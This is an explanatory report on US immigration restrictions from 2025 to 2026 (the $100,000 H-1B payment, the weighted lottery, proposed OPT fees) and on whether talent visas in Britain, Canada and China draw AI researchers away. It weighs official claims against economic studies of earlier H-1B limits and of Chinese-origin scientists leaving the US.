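# Rival countries' AI talent visas and US immigration restrictions

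## The US restrictions and the claim that they push AI talent abroad

Britain, Canada and China run visa programmes to attract skilled foreign scientists and engineers. Politicians and commentators often describe these programmes as responses to US immigration restrictions. Since September 2025, the US government has tried to make several of the visas that foreign graduates rely on far more expensive or harder to get. Critics say this policy sends artificial intelligence (AI) talent to competitors. The Trump administration says the policy stops employers from replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers.

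In this debate, "talent" can mean AI researchers, technology workers in general, or everyone with a science degree. AI researchers, whom tracking studies usually define as people who publish papers at leading AI conferences, are by far the smallest of these groups. Technology workers make up most holders of the main US work visa. A rule that greatly affects outsourced programmers may barely affect AI researchers.

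### From student visa to green card

In *Closing America's Front Door* (2026), Connor O'Brien of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes how most foreign-born scientists enter the US workforce. They start on a student visa, usually the F-1. Optional Practical Training (OPT) then lets foreign graduates of US universities work in their field while still on that visa. A university official must recommend the student, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles visa petitions, must authorise the work. The basic period is 12 months, and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can add 24 more. According to O'Brien, OPT brings more graduates into American jobs each year than any work visa.

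The next stage is the H-1B, a temporary visa for graduates in specialised jobs, which ties the worker to a sponsoring employer. It normally lasts three years and can be extended to six. Private companies compete for 85,000 new "cap-subject" places a year, 20,000 of them for people with advanced US degrees, and a lottery decides who may apply. Universities and some research bodies are "cap-exempt" and can hire at any time without the lottery. A new PhD graduate seeking an H-1B therefore has to get through the lottery to join an AI company, but not to take a university post.

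The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. Employers sponsor some graduates straight from OPT, but most are already on a work visa when they are sponsored. Most employer-sponsored green cards require labour certification early in the process. The US Labor Department reports in the Federal Register's *Improving Wage Protections* (2026) that 57.6% of the applications employers filed for this certification in fiscal year 2024 were for people already on H-1Bs.

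Every stage needs a new approval, so an applicant can fail at several points. A STEM graduate with three years of OPT can expect about three tries at the H-1B lottery. Someone who loses each time must find a cap-exempt employer, qualify for another visa, go back to studying, or leave.

### The restrictions and where they stand

On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation barring new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. The proclamation was originally set to last 12 months, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. Nate Raymond of Reuters noted in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026) that employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees before then. The new payment applied mostly to people hired from abroad. It exempted foreigners already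 in the US on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers, and anyone extending an H-1B or moving to a new employer.

Courts have mostly ruled against the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston sided with 20 states and found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). On 24 July the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend that ruling. Trump nonetheless extended the proclamation on 18 September, to September 2027. Twelve days later Judge Haywood Gilliam in Oakland also ruled against it, on the narrower ground that the agencies had skipped the required rule-making procedures. Keerthi Ramesh reported in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (2026) that the government was not collecting the fee. She also reported that the US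 Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had lost its own challenge to the president's authority and was appealing. The government could fix the procedural fault that Gilliam found by issuing a proper rule, but that would not fix the lack of authority that Sorokin found.

Other changes affect graduates already in the country. The H-1B lottery used to give every entry the same chance. Since 27 February 2026 it has favoured better-paid jobs by entering a worker at the highest of four wage levels four times and one at the lowest level once. *2026 H-1B Employer Punch List* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites a USCIS forecast that selections would fall by about 48% at the lowest level and rise by about 55% at the third. The change should help a researcher whom an AI company pays well above the going rate, and hurt a graduate starting on an ordinary entry-level wage. In March the Labor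 Department also proposed raising the minimum pay that employers must offer. For entry-level jobs, the minimum would rise from roughly the 17th percentile of comparable local wages to the 34th, according to *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a final rule to end open-ended stays for foreign students, who can currently remain as long as they comply with their visa terms. The rule would have limited stays to four years unless students applied for an extension, a difficulty for anyone on a long PhD. It never took effect. Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Massachusetts postponed it in September and struck it down on 16 November, finding it "arbitrary and capricious" and beyond the department's powers, as Billal Rahman reported in *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*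 (2026). Two days after the judgment, *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (The Dispute Index, 2026) listed a possible government appeal as an open question.

Two DHS proposals would cost far more. In August, DHS proposed charging $103,265 for every cap-subject petition, on top of existing fees, in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). DHS says the fee is meant to recover part of the cost of running the legal immigration system. Unlike the $100,000 payment, it would apply to a graduate moving from OPT to an H-1B without leaving the country. In October, DHS proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first OPT and $30,000 for each later one in *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). The university would have to pay before recommending the student. If a STEM graduate used all three years of OPT and then took an H-1B at a company, the new fees would total $203,265, split between the university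 and the employer.

| Measure | Would it reach a new graduate already in the US? | Latest reported status, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 payment | Rarely; mainly if the worker must collect a visa abroad | Extended to September 2027, but courts have blocked it |
| Weighted lottery | Yes, at cap-subject employers | In force |
| Higher minimum wages | Yes | Proposed |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Yes | Struck down before taking effect |
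| $103,265 fee | Yes, at cap-subject employers | Proposed |
| OPT fees | Yes | Proposed; comment period closed 9 November |

Of the six measures, only the weighted lottery was in force against new graduates in November 2026. Employers and students may still have reacted to the others, since people choose a university or a job years ahead and cannot know which rules will survive. But the OPT fee was not yet in force, so any claim that it has already driven researchers out mistakes the order of events.

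### The argument in four steps

The claim that these restrictions push AI talent to competitors is really a chain of four claims:

1. The restrictions reduce the number of AI researchers who come to the US or stay there.
2. Those whom the US loses go to work in a rival country.
3. The rival's visa programme draws people who would not have gone there because of the US restrictions alone.
4. The shift is large enough to matter for AI.

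O'Brien argues that the fees on Optional Practical Training (OPT) would "essentially destroy" the programme and that many would-be top researchers would then leave after graduating, if they came at all. Patrick Shen, writing for the Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (2026), concedes that DHS has documented serious fraud in OPT. But he calls the fee a prohibitive tax on the start of the country's talent pipeline, one that would fall mostly on students, schools and employers who have done nothing wrong. Fanta Aw, head of NAFSA, an association of international educators, warned that driving students away would hurt American innovation and "global leadership", in a statement carried by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026). The Chamber and NAFSA both speak for institutions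 that would bear the costs, which is a reason to seek evidence from other sources but not to dismiss their claims. All three critics discuss students, scientists or skilled workers in general, so their arguments apply to AI researchers only if AI researchers respond as the wider group does.

The second step can fail even if the first holds, because people the US turns away can end up in several places. *Diversion* means working in a third country instead of the US, as when an Indian engineer bound for California settles in Toronto. *Return* means going back to the country of origin, or never leaving it. In *offshoring*, the American employer keeps the worker but places the job abroad because it cannot bring the worker in. Rival countries gain different things from each. For example, an American company's laboratory in London adds to Britain's pool of skilled people, but the company still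 controls the research and takes the profits.

A restriction may also produce none of these outcomes. Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026) found that Indian technology firms were registering fewer new workers for the lottery and relying more on visa extensions, transfers and local hiring. These firms fill the jobs with people already in the US, and the workers they would otherwise have sent may stay in the same jobs at home.

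Return migration also complicates the third step, particularly for China. A Chinese researcher who gives up on the US and takes a post in Beijing has gone to a rival, but China's new visa for young foreign scientists did not cause the move, because Chinese citizens need no visa to live in China. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to Britain's Global Talent visa and to the open work permits that Canada has offered H-1B holders. Someone with a firm job offer in London might otherwise have come on an ordinary work visa, so the number of visas issued under a programme is an upper limit on how many people it added.

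O'Brien argues that losing even a small number of scientists could matter. He cites a review by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, of recent American winners of major science prizes, including the Nobel and the Turing Award in computing. It found that 47% were foreign-born and that two-thirds of those, nearly a third of all the winners, first came as students. If a few exceptional people do a large part of the work, losing a few dozen of them could matter more than losing thousands of ordinary visa holders. O'Brien also points to research finding that immigrant scientists in the US are far more productive than those who migrate elsewhere. This makes each departure a greater loss for the US, but it also suggests that the receiving country gains less than the US loses.

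### The case for the restrictions

The administration has a different view of who uses these visas. In a proclamation (Federal Register, 2025), Trump said that information technology workers' share of the H-1B programme had grown from 32% in 2003 to an average of more than 65% over the latest five years, and that outsourcing companies had become some of its heaviest users. These companies supply staff to other businesses, often at lower cost. He cited one study of technology workers that estimated a 36% saving on entry-level H-1B jobs.

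In September 2026 he added an executive order, *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (2026), that tells officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs when they handle H-1B cases. In it, he estimates that H-1B workers earn at least $9,000 less than comparable Americans, and up to $20,000 less in industries that depend on the visa. He also argues that the visa itself sends jobs abroad, because outsourcing firms use H-1B teams to learn a client's work and then move it overseas. He says such abuse discourages Americans from careers in science and technology and so puts US leadership at risk, which makes this an argument about the domestic supply of talent.

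Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists the results the administration cited when it extended the $100,000 payment. Large outsourcing firms had cut their lottery registrations by 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055. The share of registrations for people with advanced US degrees had risen from 45.1% to 66.1%, and 46.3% of registrations were for jobs at the top two wage levels. More than 700 petitions had gone through with the $100,000 paid.

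If these numbers are right, they give some reason to doubt that the first step of the critics' argument holds for AI. The 92% fall was among large outsourcing firms, and each registration they drop improves the odds for an AI company that stays in the lottery. But the newsletter gives no total for all employers, so its figures don't show how much of any overall decline came from outsourcing, and IANS described the fall more broadly, as one among major technology companies. The universities' exemption also supports the administration's case, because the $103,265 fee would not apply to most petitions from universities, where many AI researchers work. But the protection is only partial, because those universities would face the OPT fee, and a researcher who left one for a company would become subject to the cap. The companies best able to pay would probably pay, which leaves start-ups more exposed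 than the largest laboratories.

It is harder to attribute the change to the $100,000 payment, because the weighted lottery first applied to the same round of registrations and gave employers a separate reason to put forward better-paid candidates. The newsletter gives no earlier figure to compare with the 46.3%, and I have found no way to separate the effects of the two policies using these totals.

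There is also little evidence so far of the promised benefit to American graduates. In 2025, Trump cited unemployment of 6.1% among recent computer science graduates and 7.5% among those in computer engineering. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, replied in *Analysis of Claims in Presidential Proclamation on H-1B Visas* (2025) that the data were two years old and came from small samples, and that the rates had been far lower in 2022. Among recent graduates in all subjects, unemployment went from 5.8% in September 2025 to 5.7% in June 2026, while the share working in jobs that do not need a degree rose from 41.8% to 42.0%. Critics can fairly say that graduate unemployment barely moved, but the June figures came too early to show most of any effect, because the workers missing from the 2026 lottery would not have started their jobs until October.

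## What Britain, Canada and China offer, and how many people have come

Britain, Canada and China have each created a visa or permit that lets skilled foreigners come without first finding an employer. Only Britain's was clearly open to new applicants in autumn 2026. Canada's filled up in two days in July 2023. The government promised a successor but, a year later, appears not to have opened it. China's K visa has been law since October 2025, but no public figure appears to exist for how many people have received one.

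### Britain's Global Talent visa

Britain opened the Global Talent visa in February 2020 to replace an older scheme for people of "exceptional talent". Applicants need either a prize from an official list or an endorsement from a recognised body as a leader or potential leader in their field. They do not need a job offer, and there is no annual cap. Visa holders can take almost any job and can renew the visa as long as they earn money in their field, according to the law firm Burness Paull.

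The wait for settlement, the British term for permanent residence, depends on the endorsement. Prizewinners wait three years, as do people endorsed by the Royal Society, the British Academy or the Royal Academy of Engineering. Tech Nation assesses technology applicants. Those it rates as leaders also wait three years, but those it rates as potential leaders wait five, so an AI academic may settle two years sooner than a promising AI engineer. The government has also proposed a longer wait for most visa holders, potentially 10 or 15 years, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026). If Global Talent holders keep their three-year track, the visa will become much more attractive relative to an ordinary work visa.

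Academics and researchers can win endorsement through a post at an approved organisation, an individual fellowship, a grant from an approved funder, or peer review. In August 2026 the government added more than 100 commercial research businesses to the approved organisations, which had previously been universities and other research institutions, according to BAL's *United Kingdom* (2026), an alert from an immigration law firm. Much AI research happens inside companies, so this may matter more for AI than anything else Britain has changed since 2020. It also makes the visa a little more like an ordinary one, because a company researcher can now qualify through an employer's offer, though the researcher can then leave that employer and keep the visa.

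Applicants and universities complain mostly about the visa's cost. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) cites research suggesting that the visa costs more than its equivalents in other leading science nations. The government has chosen to pay the fees of selected people only. According to the UK government's *UK Launches Global Talent Drive to Attract World-Leading Researchers and Innovators* (2025), ministers set up a taskforce in June 2025 to find and approach people abroad, and created a £54 million fund to cover researchers' moving, research and visa costs over five years. Sir Adrian Smith, president of the Royal Society, welcomed the money but said that the "sky-high upfront costs" of visas should be the top priority.

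In January 2026 the British government promised to refund visa fees for some people in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. It also doubled the taskforce's resources and told it to start with AI. A month later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised a dedicated AI stream with refunds and faster processing, according to City AM's *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent*.

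These schemes pay for very few people. The £54 million fund should bring up to 80 scientists. By January 2026 it had recruited eight, and four had arrived. The other four included two computer scientists, Katie Seaborn from Tokyo and Dong Ma from Singapore, so neither was leaving an American post. Another £25 million will pay for AI fellowships worth up to £5 million each, enough for five academics and their teams at the full rate. Even five could matter if O'Brien is right about small numbers of scientists.

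The visa itself has brought far more people. Burness Paull counts 16,552 visas for main applicants abroad between the launch and September 2025, or about 2,900 a year, compared with an average of about 290 under the scheme it replaced. The Home Office also approved 17,170 applications from people already in Britain, including people switching from other visas and earlier arrivals renewing theirs. Adding the two figures would count some people twice, so 16,552 is the better guide to newcomers. It is still an upper limit, since a person can get a visa and never travel. It also covers every field from sculpture to software, so AI researchers can only be a fraction of the total.

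The count also stops less than two weeks after Trump signed the proclamation of 19 September 2025, so almost all of the tenfold growth came before the $100,000 payment. Any effect of the payment on British visas would appear only in later figures.

### Canada's two offers to H-1B holders

In June 2023 Canada announced an open work permit for people who held an H-1B and lived in the US. It lasted up to three years and let them work for almost any employer in Canada, with no job offer needed. Their spouses and children could also apply to work or study. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) set a limit of 10,000 main applicants, opened applications on 16 July and reached the limit the next day.

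Those 10,000 applications do not show how many people moved. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that by 30 September 2023 the department had received about 14,200 applications, including those from family members, had approved about 6,100, and was still processing the rest. The final number of approvals was probably higher, because IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2024) says the department later agreed to process applications that had arrived over the limit before the online portal closed, and let family members keep applying until September 2024. Neither document gives the number who moved, and there appears to be no public count of how many came or stayed.

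Many approved applicants may never have moved to Canada. An H-1B holder risked little by applying, because approval did not oblige anyone to leave the US. In *It took just 48 hours for Canada’s work permit scheme* (The American Bazaar, 2023), Shalini Shah described the permit as an option in case things went badly. Sumit Singh, a Bay Area technology worker who had not applied, thought most applicants were treating it as a "plan B". Two interviews are weak evidence about thousands of people, but the low risk of applying also suggests that many applied without firm plans to move.

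Some of those who moved may have kept the same employer. IRCC noted that thousands of technology workers are employed by companies with large operations in both countries. An engineer's move on the permit from a company's Seattle office to its Vancouver office would be closer to offshoring than to diversion.

The permit also lasted at most three years, so anyone who took it up in autumn 2023 would have needed permanent residence or another permit by autumn 2026. The usual ways to get permanent residence are Express Entry (Canada's points system for skilled immigrants) and nomination by a province.

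Canada made its second offer after the $100,000 payment. In Budget 2025, published that November, the government promised H-1B holders an accelerated route, and in December IRCC said in *CIMM* (2025) that the route would launch "in the coming months". The following July, Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reported that it still had no eligibility rules, application process or launch date. The site suggested that Ottawa might be holding back because of its trade dispute with Washington, but offered no evidence. *Canadian Immigration Changes in 2026*, by the lawyer Sobirov (2026), lists no such launch among the changes up to 15 November. The list concentrates on business immigration, so the omission suggests but does not prove that the route is still closed.

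The same budget set aside up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, many times the size of Britain's £54 million fund. About C$1 billion of it will pay for university research chairs over 13 years, and C$400 million will equip their laboratories. The money is for academics, a group more likely to include AI researchers than the technology workers and other H-1B professionals eligible for the 2023 permit. IRCC promised the recruits priority processing of their work permits.

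Canada is recruiting talent from abroad while cutting other immigration. Sobirov reports that the government cut its target for new temporary residents to 385,000 in 2026, more than 40% below the 2025 target. Arrivals have fallen even faster. Campbell (2026), in *Student and Worker Arrivals to Canada Fall 63% in 2026*, counts 195,335 new students and workers between January and August. IRCC has said that recruiting talent will not raise total immigration, so every H-1B holder it admits will take a place that could have gone to someone else.

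Canada's tighter immigration limits mainly affect people outside the country. Canada still plans to admit 380,000 permanent residents a year, and its November 2026 budget would let up to 200,000 temporary residents already there become permanent by the end of 2027. That should help those who came on the 2023 permit and stayed. An engineer applying from California has a harder time because, by July 2026, IRCC had not invited anyone through Express Entry's category for science and technology occupations for more than two years.

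### China's K visa

China's cabinet, the State Council, created the K visa for "foreign young scientific and technological talents" in a two-sentence law, *The Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Administration* (2025), which left other authorities to decide who qualifies. The State Council adopted the change on 16 July 2025, and the visa took effect on 1 October.

Four government departments added some detail in August, as China Daily's *China rolls out new visa type for young science talent* (2025) reported. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject from a prestigious university or research institute, or a teaching or research position at one. They do not need a Chinese employer or an invitation. The departments said age would count but gave no limit. KPMG's *中国新增K字类普通签证，招募外国青年科技人才* (2025) listed what the departments had yet to settle, including the meaning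 of "young", the eligible fields, the length of stay and the residence rules after entry.

Accounts differ even on whether K visa holders can work. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* said they could, without a sponsor. Wilde (2025), in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?*, reported that the visa gives no formal permission to work and that holders who found a long-term job would have to convert to a standard work visa. The official summary, *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), fits Wilde's account better. It mentions educational, cultural and scientific exchanges and "entrepreneurial and business activities", but not ordinary employment. If Wilde is right, the K visa is a permit to look for work and offers much less than Britain's visa or Canada's 2023 permit.

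The visa hardly functioned in its first months. When the online magazine Domino Theory rang the Chinese consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo in autumn 2025, staff advised anyone who hoped to reach China soon not to apply for it. A recruiter who visited the Shanghai immigration office learned that it had no detailed instructions. On 24 December the official visa centres still did not list the K visa, according to Wilde. The latest report, a law firm's guide in Vietnamese titled *Thị thực tài năng toàn cầu mới của Trung Quốc* (2026), found no embassy guidance as of May 2026, but it is a weak source and the position may have changed since. The slow start does not mean Beijing has dropped the idea, since China announced its R visa for senior specialists in 2013 and published workable rules only in 2017.

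China's National Immigration Administration issued 2.02 million visas and residence permits to foreigners in 2025 (*Border Crossings Hit Record High in 2025, Approaching 700 Million*, 2026) and 991,000 visas and related documents in the first half of 2026 (*China's Cross-Border Trips Hit a Record 369 Million in First Half*, 2026). Neither release gives a separate figure for the K visa.

Domestic opposition may explain part of the delay. By the day before the launch, a hashtag about the visa had drawn more than 60 million views on the social media platform Weibo. The Takshashila Institution's *The Talent Pill, Red or Blue?* (2025), an Indian think tank's survey of Chinese commentary, found that critics thought a bachelor's degree was too low a bar when 12.7 million Chinese students were due to graduate in 2026. Some called the likely applicants "foreign garbage", and much of the abuse targeted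 Indians. Supporters replied that outsiders would create jobs and stimulate competition in Chinese research. Wei Huaying, an associate professor at the Capital University of Economics and Business in Beijing, criticized China for doing more to attract foreign talent than to keep it.

Dan Wang, China director of the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Domino Theory that the government was moving carefully because of this reaction. Wang expected the first recipients to be people with a Chinese connection and a remarkable research record in the US or Europe. If so, the K visa would mostly serve people similar to returning Chinese scientists but with foreign passports, and would do little for the Indian engineers who dominate the H-1B programme.

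### Whether these programmes are responses to the US

Calling a programme a "response" can mean that a US restriction caused it, or only that a government is taking advantage of US policy. The programme's dates and eligibility rules help show which meaning applies.

| Measure | Adopted, opened or announced | Before or after the $100,000 payment? | Must applicants hold a US visa? |
|---|---|---|---|
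| UK Global Talent visa | February 2020 | Before | No |
| Canada's open work permit | June 2023 | Before | Yes, an H-1B |
| UK taskforce and £54 million fund | June 2025 | Before | No |
| China's K visa | July 2025 | Before | No |
| Canada's accelerated route | November 2025 | After | Yes, an H-1B |
| UK fee refunds for AI and other fields | January 2026 | After | No |
| UK extension to research companies | August 2026 | After | No |

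China's cabinet adopted the K visa two months before Trump signed the proclamation, so the payment cannot have caused it. Beijing may still have been reacting to something earlier, such as the high rate of H-1B refusals in Trump's first term.

Official statements do not settle whether these countries were responding to US restrictions, because governments have diplomatic reasons to avoid naming the US. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the K visa was meant to help young scientists from China and abroad work together, according to the Shenzhen government. British ministers tied their June 2025 drive to economic growth and did not mention US policy. China designed the K visa before the US announced the payment, but Chinese state media then promoted it as a contrast to American policy. The *Global Times* praised China's openness "at a time when some countries are turning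 inward".

Eligibility rules are better evidence because they determine whom a programme can reach. Canada's two offers are the only ones that depend on US visa status, and the 2023 permit was clearly meant to recruit from the American workforce. But it came more than two years before the $100,000 payment and was for people the US had already let in. Foreign graduates on OPT and people who had lost the H-1B lottery and gone home could not apply, although they are the people US rules push out most directly.

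Britain's later measures came after the payment, but they extend a policy already under way. Many other governments are recruiting too. The European Union announced a €500 million package for researchers in 2025, and South Korea, Germany and New Zealand have relaxed their visa rules. Some of this competition for scientists would exist whatever the US did.

### How the offers look to one engineer

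A hypothetical Indian engineer in California in November 2026 is 32, has a master's degree from a well-known American university, builds AI models for a company and holds an H-1B. She has published little. Her problem is that her H-1B will run out and she does not yet have a green card. The $100,000 payment would not affect her even if the courts revived it.

Britain would give her the most freedom if she qualified for its Global Talent visa. She could apply from California without a job offer, but Tech Nation would have to find that she is a leader or potential leader in her field, and a good salary and a solid record at work may not be enough. As a potential leader, she could settle after five years under the current rules. A research job at one of the newly approved companies might also qualify her. If neither route worked, she would need an employer to sponsor an ordinary work visa.

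In July 2023 Canada would have been by far the easiest choice, because she would have needed only her H-1B and a quick application, with no assessment of her talent. Now she would probably have to find a Canadian employer first. In September 2026 the Global Talent Stream, a fast track for companies hiring technology workers, took about nine business days to process an employer's request. Under rules that took effect on 3 November, a job offer in a high-wage occupation can also earn her up to 100 extra points in Express Entry.

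She may well qualify for China's K visa, but she cannot check whether 32 counts as young, and she would probably still need an employer before she could work. An employer willing to hire her could already sponsor the standard Z work visa, so the K visa would do little for her except let her travel before arranging a job. She would also arrive after a public argument that mainly targeted Indians.

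If she had several papers at leading AI conferences, she would have a far better chance in Britain, through peer review or a fellowship. If she were a new graduate on OPT, neither of Canada's H-1B offers would cover her, but she could still try Britain, which also has a High Potential Individual visa for recent graduates of leading foreign universities.

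## What happened after earlier US restrictions

Economists have studied two earlier H-1B restrictions through natural experiments, comparing people or firms hit harder by a policy change or lottery with similar ones hit less. These comparisons are better evidence of whether a restriction made anyone move than visa counts are. Both times, some of the lost jobs or workers turned up abroad. But both studies cover graduates in general, most of them in computing, and do not separate out AI researchers. A study of Chinese-origin scientists covers people closer to AI researchers but has no comparison group. For the $100,000 payment, there are forecasts and early signs but apparently no published measurement of hiring abroad.

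### Jobs that American companies moved abroad

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), the economist Britta Glennon examined what American multinationals do when they cannot get the H-1B visas they want. Her first test uses the 2004 cut in the annual cap from 195,000 to 65,000. Congress added 20,000 places for people with advanced US degrees soon afterwards. Companies had never used up the larger cap, but after the cut they reached the limit every year.

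Glennon ranked multinationals by how many H-1B workers they had sought in 2001 relative to their US workforce. After the H-1B cap was cut in 2004, foreign employment rose 27% more at the heavy users than at companies that had sought no H-1B workers. The two groups had followed similar paths before the cut, so the difference is consistent with the cut pushing jobs abroad. The gap widened over time as the cap became tighter, but only the heaviest users showed a clear response.

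Heavy users of the H-1B might have expanded abroad for some other reason, such as the aftermath of the dot-com crash. Her second test avoids much of this problem. In April 2007 and April 2008, employers filed so many petitions within days that the government chose among them at random, so some companies lost more workers than others by chance. For each company, she subtracted the visas it received from those it had sought and divided the shortfall by its US workforce. A shortfall of one percentage point raised the growth of a company's foreign employment by 12% to 16%. The shortfall also depends on how many visas a company wanted, but the result held when she controlled for its number of applications.

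In the latest version of the paper, the average multinational hired about 40 people abroad for every 100 visas it was refused, and the most globalised companies hired about 90. An earlier draft put the average at about 30. The estimates don't cover what happened to the other 60 jobs in the average case, or to the workers who were refused visas. A company might have hired an American, left the post empty or dropped the project. A company that loses an Indian engineer in the lottery may also hire someone else in Bengaluru, while the engineer takes a job in London.

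The extra jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada. China and India have many engineers of their own. Canada is close to American headquarters and made it easier to bring in staff from elsewhere. China and Canada therefore gained jobs from US limits years before China's K visa or Canada's permit for H-1B holders existed, but those jobs were at American companies.

The results also bear on Trump's claim that outsourcing firms use the H-1B to move jobs overseas. Glennon found that multinationals added jobs abroad when fewer visas were available. Her data leave out the Indian outsourcing companies, however, so his claim and her finding could both be true.

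The most relevant finding for AI is that research-intensive jobs moved most. Heavy H-1B users became 6% more likely than non-users to start research in a country where they had done none. This gives some support to the second step of the critics' argument, that the people or work the US loses go to rivals. But the data end in 2014, before most of today's AI industry existed, and cover research of every kind. They also exclude universities and start-ups without foreign offices. Start-ups that lose out on H-1B workers may do worse rather than move work abroad, in which case the US loses something without a rival necessarily gaining it. Glennon told Fortune (2026) that, according to other research, such start-ups are less likely to patent, find a buyer or go public.

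### Workers who applied to Canada instead

In *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy*, Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo (2023) followed workers rather than companies. From March 2017, the first Trump administration tightened the H-1B rules through internal memos, without changing the law. Officials stopped accepting a bachelor's degree as enough for a job unless the government's occupational handbook listed a degree as necessary. They also began to re-examine renewals from scratch and to scrutinize workers placed at another company's offices more closely. Denials rose from about 6% of petitions in 2016 to 16% in 2018. By the end of 2018, approvals were about 140,000 below their earlier trend.

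The memos hit some occupations much harder than others. In 2018 officials refused 18% of renewals and similar petitions in computing but only 4% in health care. Nationality mattered too, because some groups depended more on the US. Indian computer scientists, for example, were 60% more likely than French ones to choose the US when applying to North America. Brinatti and Guo combined the two facts into a measure of how exposed each group was:

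*exposure = the occupation's denial rate × the US share of the group's applications to the US and Canada*

They then compared Canadian applications for permanent residence from more and less exposed groups, before and after the memos. They also controlled for anything that affected a whole occupation or nationality in a given year, so a worldwide boom in programming or a general rise in emigration from India cannot explain the result. Applications from the groups moved together until 2016, but in 2018 each extra percentage point of exposure was associated with about 5.2% more applications to Canada. The average group sent 57% of its applications to the US, so a 10-percentage-point rise in the denial rate meant 5.7 points of exposure and about 30% more Canadian applications.

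Across all groups, they estimated that applications in 2018 were about 30% higher than they would have been without the US restrictions, or roughly 25 extra applications for every 100 H-1B approvals lost. These 25 can't be added to Glennon's 40 jobs, because the two figures come from different restrictions and count different things. An engineer whose American employer moved her to Toronto could also be counted in both.

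The size of this movement is easy to overstate. Canada admitted about 76,000 more skilled immigrants over 2018 and 2019, but that figure includes increases from all causes. One application for every four of the 140,000 lost approvals implies about 35,000 applications by the end of 2018. The 35,000 cannot be treated as a share of the 76,000, because the figures cover different periods and an application is not an arrival. The method is also less suited to estimating the total number who moved than to showing that exposed groups moved more than others.

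This is still the best evidence that a US restriction diverts skilled people to a third country. It is much weaker evidence that a rival's special visa draws them, because Canada had no permit for H-1B holders in 2018 and only introduced one in 2023. The applicants used the ordinary points system, which ranked people by education, experience, language and age, set no fixed limit on numbers and aimed to decide within six months. A typical H-1B applicant scored well. Canada could therefore gain from American policy without changing its own rules, and some of the people who applied for the 2023 permit might have come through the points system anyway. That route looks narrower now, after Canada's cuts and its long gap in invitations for science and technology workers, so the same number of US refusals might send fewer people to Canada.

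Canadian companies benefited from the arrivals. For a median-sized firm in skilled services, each additional immigrant hired in 2017 and 2018 was associated with 3.2% higher sales in 2018, and exports made up about 40% of the growth. Firms also hired about one more Canadian-born worker for every two new immigrants, although average earnings fell at the firms most exposed to the inflow. The sales and hiring results held when Brinatti and Guo excluded multinationals, so transfers of staff from the US by American companies do not fully explain Canada's gain.

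To estimate the overall gains and losses, they built a model of trade and migration. In the model, computer scientists in Canada's skilled services lose 2.9% of their welfare, a measure based on what their wages can buy, while lower-skilled workers in those sectors gain about 0.9%. Canadians as a whole gain 0.2%. The pattern is roughly reversed in the US, where computer scientists in the same sectors gain 0.7%, lower-skilled workers lose 0.3%, and the total is near zero. This partly supports the administration, since the Americans the policy was meant to protect do benefit. Their gain would be up to 25% larger if Canadian and other foreign firms could not sell competing services to Americans.

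Most of the people diverted to Canada were probably not AI researchers. The memos most affected programmers whose jobs did not strictly require a degree and staff working at a client's site. An AI researcher with a PhD and a job at a technology company was at less risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* compares the two papers and notes that neither addresses whether H-1B workers have skills that are scarce or common in the US, which is the main question for AI.

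### Chinese-origin scientists after 2018

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, and dropped the name in early 2022. In universities, the initiative mostly pursued scientists who had failed to disclose Chinese links when they applied for federal grants. Authorities publicly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted about two dozen. The initiative was not an immigration restriction, but it is relevant here because it made the US less attractive to Chinese nationals, who matter most in the argument about China.

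Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, tracked departures by looking for scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions of the version published in 2023, reports 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period and increased by 75% after the China Initiative began.

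In 2010, 48% of those who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong. By 2021, that share had risen to 67%. Moves to China, where Chinese citizens can return without a visa, roughly quadrupled from about 430 a year to about 1,760, while moves to all other countries less than doubled, from about 470 to about 870.

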